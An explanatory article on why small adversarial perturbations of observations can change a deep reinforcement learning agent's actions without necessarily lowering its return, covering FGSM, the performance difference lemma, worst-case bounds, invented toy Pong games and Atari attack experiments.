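# Why small adversarial perturbations of observations need not lower a reinforcement learning agent's return

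## Observations, perturbations and episode return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes an input, often a picture, and outputs the agent's action. A change to the input that is too small for a person to notice can alter this output. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation when someone designs it to do harm. An attacker can therefore change what the agent does, but this does not necessarily reduce the reward the agent collects, and the size of the perturbation is only a weak guide to whether it will.

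### States, actions and return

At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a teaching guide to the field, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the environment at that moment, from the observation, which may leave things out. In a video game, the state is the internal memory of the machine running the game, and the observation is the picture on the screen. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities.

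One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the reward that the agent accumulates over it:

$$R = r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Training algorithms often use a discounted return instead, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point earned now. Game scores are undiscounted, so a score that is lower by ten means the agent earned ten fewer points.

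The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π from there. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π afterwards. The difference between two action values in the same state is the change in expected return from taking one action instead of the other once. If "up" has an action value of 5.0 and "down" has one of 4.9, an agent that goes down by mistake and then follows π loses 0.1 points on average.

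### Pong and Space Invaders

Much of the evidence on attacked agents comes from Atari 2600 games. The standard agent descends from the deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih et al. (2013) trained on seven of these games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network estimates the value of each legal action, and outside training the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

The agent's input contains much less information than the screen. Mnih and colleagues converted each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels to grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84, and stacked the last four frames into one observation. The stacking matters because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a single frame does not show velocity, such as which way a ball is moving. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds its Atari observations as 84 × 84 × 4 arrays. An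 attacker alters the 28,224 numbers in such an array.

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle against a computer opponent on the left. A player scores by getting the ball past the other paddle, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the software most researchers use to run these games. The reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, and the episode ends when either side has 21 points. The return is the agent's score minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 if the agent never scores to +21 if the opponent never does, and a 21–15 win gives +6. An episode has at most 41 points but lasts thousands of frames, nearly all with a reward of zero, according to *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018).

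Some versions of the game also override the agent's choices without any attacker. The version in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) carries out the chosen action with probability 0.75 and otherwise repeats the previous action. An agent that plays well in this version does so even though the game overrides up to a quarter of its decisions.

In Space Invaders, the agent steers a laser cannon and shoots at rows of descending invaders. According to the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* page, the agent earns points for each invader destroyed, with more for the back rows, and the game ends when enemy fire has taken the last life or the invaders reach the earth. There is no negative reward. A missed ball in Pong immediately subtracts one point, whereas a lost life in Space Invaders lowers the return only by the points the agent would have gone on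 to collect, which could be many or none. The same number of mistakes can therefore change the two scores by quite different amounts.

### What an observation attack changes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined this kind of attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the environment is in state s, the attacker replaces the agent's observation with a perturbed version ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment moves on from the true state s. (The notation treats the observation as if it were the state, a common shorthand.) For example, an attacker can make the ball in Pong appear lower than it is without changing its course. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives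 into a wall.

The agent now behaves according to an attacked policy, written π∘ν: first the perturbation, then the old policy. Its value is the ordinary expected return, with the actions drawn from the perturbed observations:

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))$$

Zhang and colleagues observe that once the agent's policy π and the adversary ν are fixed, the two merge into a single policy, and the usual theory applies to it unchanged. An observation attack therefore replaces one policy with another in the same game, and the damage is the difference between the two policies' returns. Changes to the pixels affect that difference only through the agent's actions.

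### Measuring a perturbation and making one

A norm turns a perturbation, which is a long list of pixel changes, into one number. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Take a picture of four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and perturb it in two ways:

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
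|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two perturbations are equally large in the ℓ1 norm, but one is four times as large as the other in the ℓ∞ norm. Any statement of perturbation size, usually written ε, therefore needs to specify the norm.

The same ε can permit very different perturbations under different norms. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared attacks under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, with limits scaled to ε, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $\varepsilon d$ respectively, where d is the number of inputs. For an Atari observation, d is 28,224. At ε = 0.001, the ℓ∞ attacker may shift every input by a thousandth, while the ℓ1 attacker may make changes that total about 28, enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white. In one of the paper's Pong examples, the best ℓ1 perturbation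 drew a fake ball below the real one.

Their tool was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had devised for image classifiers. The formula is short:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the input, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss, which grows as the network's answer moves away from y. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ at each pixel gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by ε in that direction, whatever the gradient's magnitude, so the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of ε.

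Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such tiny steps matter because their effects add up across inputs. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. With 28,224 inputs, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the change is 0.28. Random noise mostly cancels out. If the weights all have the same magnitude, moving each input up or down by ε at random typically shifts the sum 168 times less (the square root of 28,224). The size of a perturbation therefore doesn't determine its effect within the network, even before reward is considered.

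An agent has no correct label to use as y, so Huang and colleagues used the action the policy ranked highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. For a DQN agent, which outputs action values rather than probabilities, they first converted the values into probabilities. FGSM in this form pushes the agent away from its highest-ranked action without specifying which action replaces it, so it is an untargeted attack. The loss J measures how strongly the policy favours that action, not how much reward depends on it.

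### Where the comparison with image classifiers breaks down

The study of these attacks grew out of image classification, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places their theoretical roots there. OpenAI's guide describes a policy over a fixed list of actions as "like a classifier". It takes in an image and outputs a score for each action. An action flip, a step at which the perturbation makes the agent choose a different action, corresponds to a misclassification.

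For a classifier, though, the misclassification is the damage. The tester scores each image separately against its true label, so on a test of a thousand images, each right answer that an attack turns into a wrong one lowers accuracy by exactly a tenth of a percentage point. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to drive a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%, that error rate fully measured the damage.

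Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* why attacks on agents can't be scored like attacks on classifiers. An agent is not given a correct action for each frame, and often several actions are equally good. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any wrong classification, whereas an attack on an agent is measured by how much it reduces the agent's reward. The attacker can also choose when to attack, and in an episode of L steps there are $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to attack.

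The agent's actions also determine what it receives next. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph, but an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way gets a different next frame and has to play on from there. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the trajectory for this reason, and *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents in continuous control, treats the problem as more complex than misclassification. Compounding often hurts the agent, but the agent can also use later actions to correct a mistake, which a classifier can't do. For example, a paddle one step out of place can move back before the ball arrives.

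### The claim

A small perturbation may change an agent's action without lowering its return. The attacked policy can differ from the original in some states and still earn as much on average, or even more. Returns are compared on average because scores vary from one episode to the next even without an attacker; Huang and colleagues averaged every result over ten episodes. The size of a perturbation also does not determine how much return is lost. Two attacks with the same ε under the same norm, against the same agent in the same game, can reduce its reward by very different amounts.

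Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Pong. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. At step 84, when the ball was close, a small perturbation changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and it missed the ball. This single example does not show how often each case occurs, which would have to be measured in experiments.

ε determines which perturbations the attacker can use. A larger ε allows all the perturbations that a smaller one does, so the reduction in expected return under the strongest possible attack never shrinks as ε grows. This need not hold for a particular method such as FGSM, which picks one perturbation from the set without using the return to choose it.

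Small perturbations can still be harmful. The argument does not rule out the possibility that the strongest attack at a very small ε would eliminate an agent's entire return. Even plain FGSM with an ε of 0.001 cut scores by half or more in many of Huang and colleagues' tests, although a perturbation that small disappears when the image is rounded to ordinary 8-bit pixels.

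## Theory: how a changed action becomes lost return

A perturbation lowers the return only if it changes an action, the new action is worth less than the original, and the attacked agent reaches the states where such changes lose a lot of return. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, trace how a perturbed observation changes the policy and how the changed policy changes the value. They point out that the effect of an observation on the return depends on both the agent's network and the environment, whereas the effect of a changed policy depends only on the environment. The size of a perturbation therefore directly affects only which actions change. How much return those changes lose depends on the game and on how well the agent plays it.

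### From perturbation to action flip

A perturbation changes a DQN agent's action when it raises another action's estimated value above that of the original choice. The gap between the two values varies from frame to frame. If the network estimates 5.00 for "up" and 4.98 for "down", a relative shift of just over 0.02 is enough to change the action, but the same shift would not change it if the estimate for "down" were 4.00. A stochastic policy has no such threshold. The perturbation changes the action probabilities, and the agent draws a different action in a corresponding share of cases.

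Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, mapped an agent's choices around a single frame of Pong. They shifted the image along two perpendicular directions, one from an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 and the other random. At each point they drew seven actions from the policy and plotted the most common one. The map was fragmented, and small shifts could change the action. On a map like this, a longer step in the same direction can cross a patch of one action and land in a patch of another, or of the original one. So even the number of changed actions need not rise steadily with ε for a fixed direction, although a map of one frame can't show how often this happens over a game.

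### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula connects flips to return. It uses the advantage, which is the difference between the value of taking an action once and the value of the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here s is the true state, including the recent frames that make up the agent's observation.

Now let the attacked agent play from a starting state $s_0$, and judge each of its actions by the original policy's advantage. At step t it takes action $a_t$, receives the reward $r_t$ and arrives in $s_{t+1}$. By the definition of the action value, the expected advantage of that action is

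$$\mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\right]$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps from 0 to m. The value of each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign (as the state the agent arrives in) and once with a minus sign (as the state it leaves), so these terms cancel. What remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] + \gamma^{m+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s_{m+1})\right] - V^\pi(s_0)$$

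As m grows, the middle term on the right shrinks to nothing, and the sum of rewards becomes the value of the attacked policy. This gives the performance difference lemma:

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

The distribution d gives the share of time the attacked policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted: $d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$. The factor 1/(1−γ) converts an average per step into a total and equals 100 for γ = 0.99.

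Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, while studying how much a policy change during training can help or hurt. They scale all values by 1−γ, which doesn't change the formula's form. The derivation above uses unscaled values and follows the proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025). The lemma holds for any two policies, including one produced by an attacker.

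For undiscounted game scores, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which traces the lemma back to work by Howard in 1960, gives a version for episodes of at most H steps. Write J for the expected score and $d_h$ for the distribution of states that the attacked policy reaches at step h. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi\circ\nu) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h}\left[\sum_a \big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid\nu(s))\big)\,Q_h^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

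For an agent that always takes its top action, the inner sum is zero at every step where the attack leaves the action unchanged. When the attack flips the action, the sum equals the action value of the original choice minus that of the replacement. The expected loss in score is therefore the expected number of flips times the average loss per flip. For example, 500 flips that lose 0.002 points each lower the score by one point, while 20 flips that lose a full point each lower it by 20.

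Flips with zero advantage don't change the return, however many there are. A flip with positive advantage raises it, but no action improves on an optimal policy, so all of that policy's advantages are zero or negative and no attack can increase its expected return. An imperfect agent can gain if some flips correct its mistakes, and later experiments contain examples. "Optimal" here means optimal for the return that the tester measures. An agent that is optimal for a discounted return may still be able to improve its undiscounted score.

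The formula evaluates the original policy's advantages in the states that the attacked policy visits. Kakade and Langford describe the problem of using the wrong states as a mismatch of measures. A tester might record an unattacked game, calculate how much return a flip would lose in each recorded frame, and average the results. This estimate is accurate only when flips are rare, because once flips accumulate, the agent spends its time in states that are not in the recording.

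### Flips that cost little or nothing

How much return a changed action can lose depends on the action gap, the difference in expected return between the best and second-best actions in a state. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) introduced the idea to explain why agents often play almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far from correct. The paper is about errors left over from training, but the same reasoning applies to perturbed observations, which also make the network's estimates wrong.

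Suppose that the estimate for every action is within δ of its true value under optimal play, written Q*. If the agent nevertheless picks action b over the best action a, the estimate for b must be at least as high as that for a. This is possible only if

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) \le 2\delta$$

With δ = 0.05, no single wrong choice can lose more than 0.1 points, and the agent still chooses an action that is better by a full point until δ reaches 0.5. Small errors therefore change only decisions between actions of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice loses little return.

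Farahmand turned this into a bound on the total loss for problems with two actions. He assumed that small gaps are uncommon, in the sense that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most $c\,t^{\zeta}$, where a higher ζ means fewer near-ties. The bound is

$$\text{loss} \le 2^{1+\zeta}\, c\, C\, \delta^{1+\zeta}$$

Each mistake loses at most 2δ, and mistakes are possible in at most a share $c(2\delta)^\zeta$ of states, so the bound contains the product of the two, $c(2\delta)^{1+\zeta}$. With ζ = 1, halving the error δ cuts the bound to a quarter. In a test problem with 500 states in a row and γ = 0.95, the estimation error after k rounds of computation shrank like $\gamma^k$, while the loss shrank like $\gamma^{1.85k}$. At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its starting level and the loss to about 0.9%.

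The remaining factor, C, measures how much more time an agent might spend in some states than an optimal agent. If errors can carry the agent into states that optimal play never reaches, C is infinite and the bound is useless. When the errors come from an attacker, a small ε does not guarantee a small δ, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up inside the network. Many agents also output action probabilities without estimating values. Such an agent may favour an action by 51% to 49% in a state where the choice decides a point, and by 99% to 1% where the choice makes no difference. The action gap explains why many flips lose little return, but it does not prove that a small perturbation causes only such flips.

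Some gaps are exactly zero because several of a game's actions do the same thing. Pong has six legal actions, but Kos and Song checked each by hand and found only three distinct effects: doing nothing, moving the paddle up and moving it down. A flip between two versions of "up" changes the recorded action but has no effect on the game. If each effect has two versions and a flip picks one of the other five actions at random, one flip in five is harmless in this way. The true share could well be higher for an untargeted attack, because two versions of the same move have the same true value. A network that estimates values well will score them almost equally, so the duplicate is often the easiest action to raise to the highest score.

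Duplicate actions are only part of the explanation. When Kos and Song merged the equivalent actions and redrew their map, the map was still fragmented, with real changes of direction close to the original image. Those changes would have little effect on the return only if the paddle's direction didn't matter at that moment.

### An invented game of Pong

A simplified game, with invented rules and numbers, lets us compute the effect of flips exactly. An episode has 21 points of 60 steps each, or 1,260 steps. The agent loses a point only if at least three of its last five actions before the ball arrives are flips, because three wrong moves leave the paddle too far away to reach the ball. Flips during the first 55 steps of a point have no effect. Without an attacker, the agent scores +21.

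If each action flips independently with probability p, the agent loses a point with probability

$$q = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

and its expected score is 21(1−2q). The table compares this with the straight line 21(1−2p), which would apply if a single step decided each point.

| Flips | Share of steps | Expected score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 20.95 | 18.9 |
| Random | 10% | 20.6 | 16.8 |
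| Random | 30% | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Three of the last five steps of every point | 5% | −21 | 18.9 |

At a random flip rate of 5%, an average episode contains 63 flips, which together lower the agent's score by 0.05 points. An attacker who places 63 flips well lowers it by 42 points, more than 800 times as much. Doubling the random flip rate from 5% to 10% multiplies the loss by about seven, because the agent loses a point only when three flips fall in the same short window. Above 50%, the curve drops below the straight line. At 70%, the score is −14.2, while the line is at −8.4.

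The performance difference lemma reproduces the figures in the table. The first two flips in the final five steps each have an advantage of zero, because the original policy would still win the point after either one. A third flip turns a certain win into a certain loss, so its advantage is −2. A state with two flips already made is therefore critical, meaning that the choice of action greatly changes the expected return. The attacked agent makes a third flip in a fraction q of the points, which gives an expected loss of 2q per point and 42q per episode.

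The original agent never makes a flip, so it never enters one of these critical states. A tester who used its unattacked games to estimate how much a flip lowers the return would get zero on every frame and predict no loss from an attack. An attacker who flipped an action only when that flip by itself lowered the expected return would never make a first flip.

The results depend on how many flips it takes to lose a point. If a single flip in the last five steps were enough, random flips at 5% would lose 23% of the points and lower the score to 11.5, well below the straight line. Real Pong lies somewhere between these versions, and only measurements can show where. In this calculation, the same number of flips can cause almost no loss or total defeat.

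### When errors compound

The paddle in the invented game starts each point afresh, but in other environments an early error spoils everything that follows. Researchers first worked out the consequences for imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's decisions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the program's errors can compound, so that the bound on how much worse it performs than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

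Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction e of the states the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The copy has roughly a chance Te of making a mistake at some point. After that it may face observations unlike any in its training and keep making mistakes for up to T more steps, so it loses at most $T^2e$ of return relative to the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that this growth is unavoidable in some problems. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. By their formula, a program that errs once in a thousand times when it sees correct inputs is expected to make about 284 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000 items, compared with one if its mistakes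 did not affect later inputs.

The attacked agent corresponds to the copy, and the original policy to the expert. In another invented game, the agent earns one point for every step before its first flip, which ends the episode. The game lasts at most 1,260 steps, as before. With random flips at a rate of 5%, the expected score is 19 out of 1,260, whereas the same flip rate over the same number of steps barely lowered the score in the invented Pong. When flips are very rare, the expected loss is close to $pT^2/2$, where $p$ is the chance of a flip at each step and $T$ is the maximum number of steps. At an average of one flip per 100,000 steps, the agent loses about 7.9 points in a game of 1,260 steps and about 31.5 in a game twice as long.

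Ross and colleagues also show that the bound on lost return depends on how well the expert could recover from the copy's mistakes. Let u be the most future return that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let e now be the rate of disagreement in the states that the copy itself visits. The copy then loses at most uTe in return compared with the expert. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task lasts, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of errors. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

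The harm from a changed action depends on whether the original policy could recover if the attack stopped. In Pong it usually can, since a new serve follows even a missed ball. In Space Invaders it can't once the last life is gone, and a walking robot that falls over may also lose the rest of its episode. Recovery also depends on the agent's training. A neural network may play badly in positions that its own good play never produced, so a changed action that leads to one can lose a lot of return even if a skilled human could easily recover. The original policy's action values already account for this weakness because they measure the return when that policy chooses all later actions.

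Kakade and Langford's main theorem shows where the change from one regime to the other takes place. It covers a policy that behaves as usual most of the time and follows a different rule with probability p at each step, which describes an attack that succeeds at random. Let L be the average cost of a flip over the states that the original policy visits, and M the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that flips have in any state. Rearranged as a limit on the damage, the theorem becomes

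$$\text{loss} \le \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\left(L + \frac{2p\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\right)$$

The term with L grows in proportion to p. The term with M covers the drift into other states, and grows with the square of p as long as p is well below 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, that limit is one flip per hundred steps. Well below it, one can estimate the loss fairly well from a recording of unattacked play, unless flips barely reduce the return in the recorded states and reduce it greatly elsewhere. At higher rates, the drift term can be the larger one. Random flips at 5% are far above the limit, so the theorem does not rule out great damage from them, although they do almost none in the invented Pong.

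### The strongest attack and the bound on its damage

Someone who relies on an agent may want to know the worst case as well as the effect of random flips. Zhang and colleagues analysed the worst case using a model they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment, consisting of its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor. An SA-MDP adds B(s), the set of observations the attacker may show the agent in state s.

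For a fixed policy π, the value under the strongest attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

The attacker picks the permitted observation that minimises the agent's immediate reward plus the value of the next state, assuming the attack continues. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation converges to the correct values from any starting guess. They also show that the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which its action is to choose an observation and its reward is the agent's loss. Checking every permitted observation is feasible only in small environments, because a game screen can be altered in too many ways.

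Because the equation counts future rewards, the strongest attack can include a step that does no immediate harm. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a myopic attacker, which treats each step separately and keeps the agent from its best action at each one, while the strongest attacker leads the agent step by step into a trap. They also prove that the strongest attack can always push the policy in some direction as far as the permitted perturbations allow. The attacker still has to find the right direction, because a large change to the policy isn't enough by itself.

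Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5 limits the damage from the strongest attack by the change it can make to the action probabilities. They measure this change by the total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. The theorem states that

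$$\max_s\left\{V^\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\right\} \le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty at a single step. If the attacker cannot change the probabilities at all, the loss is zero, and a policy that changes only slightly can lose only a limited amount.

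The constant α is very large. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900 and α is 19,802. All values lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower them by more than 200. Once the largest change in action probabilities is above about 0.01, the bound exceeds this limit and is uninformative. For a DQN agent, this change is either 0 or 1 in any state. If an attack can flip the action in even one state, including one the agent never visits, the bound rises from zero to 19,802, about a hundred times the largest possible loss.

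The performance difference lemma explains the size of the constant. Two action values can differ by at most 200, so a change of $D_{TV}$ in the probabilities can reduce the expected return by at most 200 × $D_{TV}$ at one step. Multiplying by 1/(1−γ) = 100 gives 20,000 × $D_{TV}$, almost the same figure. The calculation assumes that the attacker achieves the largest change at every step, that each change loses as much return as possible, and that the agent is always in a state where the action values differ by the full 200. Most flips in most games are far from this worst case. The result contains the square of 1/(1−γ) for the same reason that Ross and Bagnell's bound contains the square of T.

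Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use the same α to derive a bound that depends directly on perturbation size. For a network that outputs action probabilities, the loss is at most $\tfrac{1}{4}\alpha\tilde L\varepsilon$, where $\tilde L$ is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices and limits how fast its outputs can change with the input. This upper bound grows linearly with ε, but it does not predict the actual loss. With the α calculated above, the bound is below 200 only if $\tilde L\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.04. Three layers with norm 10 give $\tilde L$ = 1,000, so even ε = 0.001 makes $\tilde L\varepsilon$ equal to 1. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds can be overly pessimistic. They offer a version that uses the average change in action probabilities over the states the unattacked agent visits,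 instead of the largest change in any state, but it keeps the constant α.

The bound is loose, but the strongest attack can still reduce the return to zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. In the first state only action 2 earns a reward of 1, in the other two only action 1 does, and the attacker can make any state look like any other. With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy has a return of 100 from every state. The attacker shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others, so the agent chooses wrongly at every step and earns nothing. Each error forgoes one reward and leaves the agent in a state whose value under the original policy is still 100, so each error has an advantage of −1. Because the errors occur at every step, the lemma gives a total loss of 1/(1−γ) × 1 = 100, even though the example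 has no trap or critical state.

A policy that ignores its observations and picks either action with probability one half is worth 50 from every state, with or without an attack. It is the worse policy in the ordinary game but the better one under attack. A policy that always chooses action 1 is also unaffected by attack, and is worth 100 from the second and third states but nothing from the first. Zhang and colleagues use these two policies to prove that an SA-MDP need not have a policy that is best from every starting state. To keep the full 100 in the second and third states, the agent must always choose action 1 there. To earn anything in the first state, it must sometimes choose action 2 there, but the attacker can then lower its return in the other two states by making it observe the first.

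## Experiments that vary the size of the perturbation

In theory, a perturbation of any given size ε can reduce an agent's return by any amount, from nothing to all of it. To measure the actual loss, researchers take a trained agent, fix a method of attack, raise ε in steps and record the average score at each step, which gives a curve of return against ε. The curves from 2017 to 2021 are for small agents, mostly networks of a few layers that play Atari games. In 2026, researchers ran similar tests on larger agents that learn a model of their environment.

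### Four games, three algorithms and three norms

Huang and colleagues found that an ε of 0.001 often halved the scores of agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and two algorithms that produce stochastic policies, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best.

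Small perturbations lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm, but the size of the loss at a given ε varied. Scores fell most for DQN agents, especially under ℓ∞ attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This may be because a slight shift can replace a DQN agent's action outright but changes a stochastic policy's action only some of the time. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it compared few agents. For Seaquest, only one A3C policy played well enough to include.

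At equal ε, the ℓ1 attacks lowered scores the most. The scaling of the limits favours this result, because any perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the other two:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt d \;\Rightarrow\; \|\eta\|_1\le\varepsilon d$$

If no input changes by more than ε, the d squared changes add up to at most dε², so the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most ε√d. Any perturbation within this ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit of εd, because the ℓ1 norm of d numbers is never more than √d times their ℓ2 norm. At the same ε, the ℓ1 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the other two attackers and many more, so the strongest ℓ1 attack does at least as much damage as theirs. FGSM does not find the strongest attack, so its ranking across norms still has to be determined by experiment.

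The drop in return also depended on how much the attacker knew about the target policy. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and used them against another. At the same ε, these transferred perturbations did less damage than ones computed on the target itself, and less still when the two policies had been trained with different algorithms. For ℓ1 attacks, the difference in algorithm mattered little in most cases.

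### Random noise of the same size

Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent that played Pong from single frames of 42 by 42 pixels. For the noise, they added a random amount between 0 and a maximum β to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise with β up to 0.02 hardly affected the score, while noise with β of 0.05 or more severely reduced it. FGSM lowered the score at both sizes they tested, 0.001 and 0.005, which are far smaller.

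The way small changes add up inside a network can explain much of this difference. For example, a unit might sum the 1,764 pixels of such a frame with weights of equal magnitude, half positive and half negative. Noise with β = 0.02 would typically shift this sum about a seventh as much as FGSM with ε = 0.001, although the noise's largest pixel change is 20 times bigger. The noise also had a systematic effect, because it only brightened pixels. At β = 0.05 it brightened the picture by 0.025 on average, which may have caused part of the damage.

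*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same comparison for nine agents, one for each combination of three games (Pong, Breakout and Freeway) and three training algorithms. ε was raised from 0 to 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, and each score was averaged over ten games. Random noise caused no significant drop in score. At ε = 0.01, all five designed attacks caused a total loss of performance in every agent except one that played Freeway. For the other eight agents, the effect of a perturbation of this maximum size therefore depended on the direction in which it changed the pixels.

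### Attacking the new frame or the agent's memory

Perturbation sizes in different papers are not always comparable. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) measures ε on the 0 to 255 scale of grey levels, so its ε = 0.1 corresponds to about 0.0004 on the 0 to 1 scale. For other norms, it sets the limit to the norm of an image in which every pixel equals ε. Huang and colleagues used the same rule, but this paper applies it to a single frame of 84 by 84 pixels, for which √d is 84, so the ℓ2 limit at ε = 0.1 is 8.4 grey levels.

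They attacked DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, and averaged their results over five separately trained agents. In Space Invaders, attacks that computed a new perturbation for each frame cut Rainbow's score by more than half at an ε of at most 0.1. At an ε of at most 0.2, or about 0.0008 on the 0 to 1 scale, Rainbow scored no better than an agent that acts at random. In Pong, Air Raid and HERO, an ε of 0.2 was generally enough to reduce both kinds of agent to the score of a random agent.

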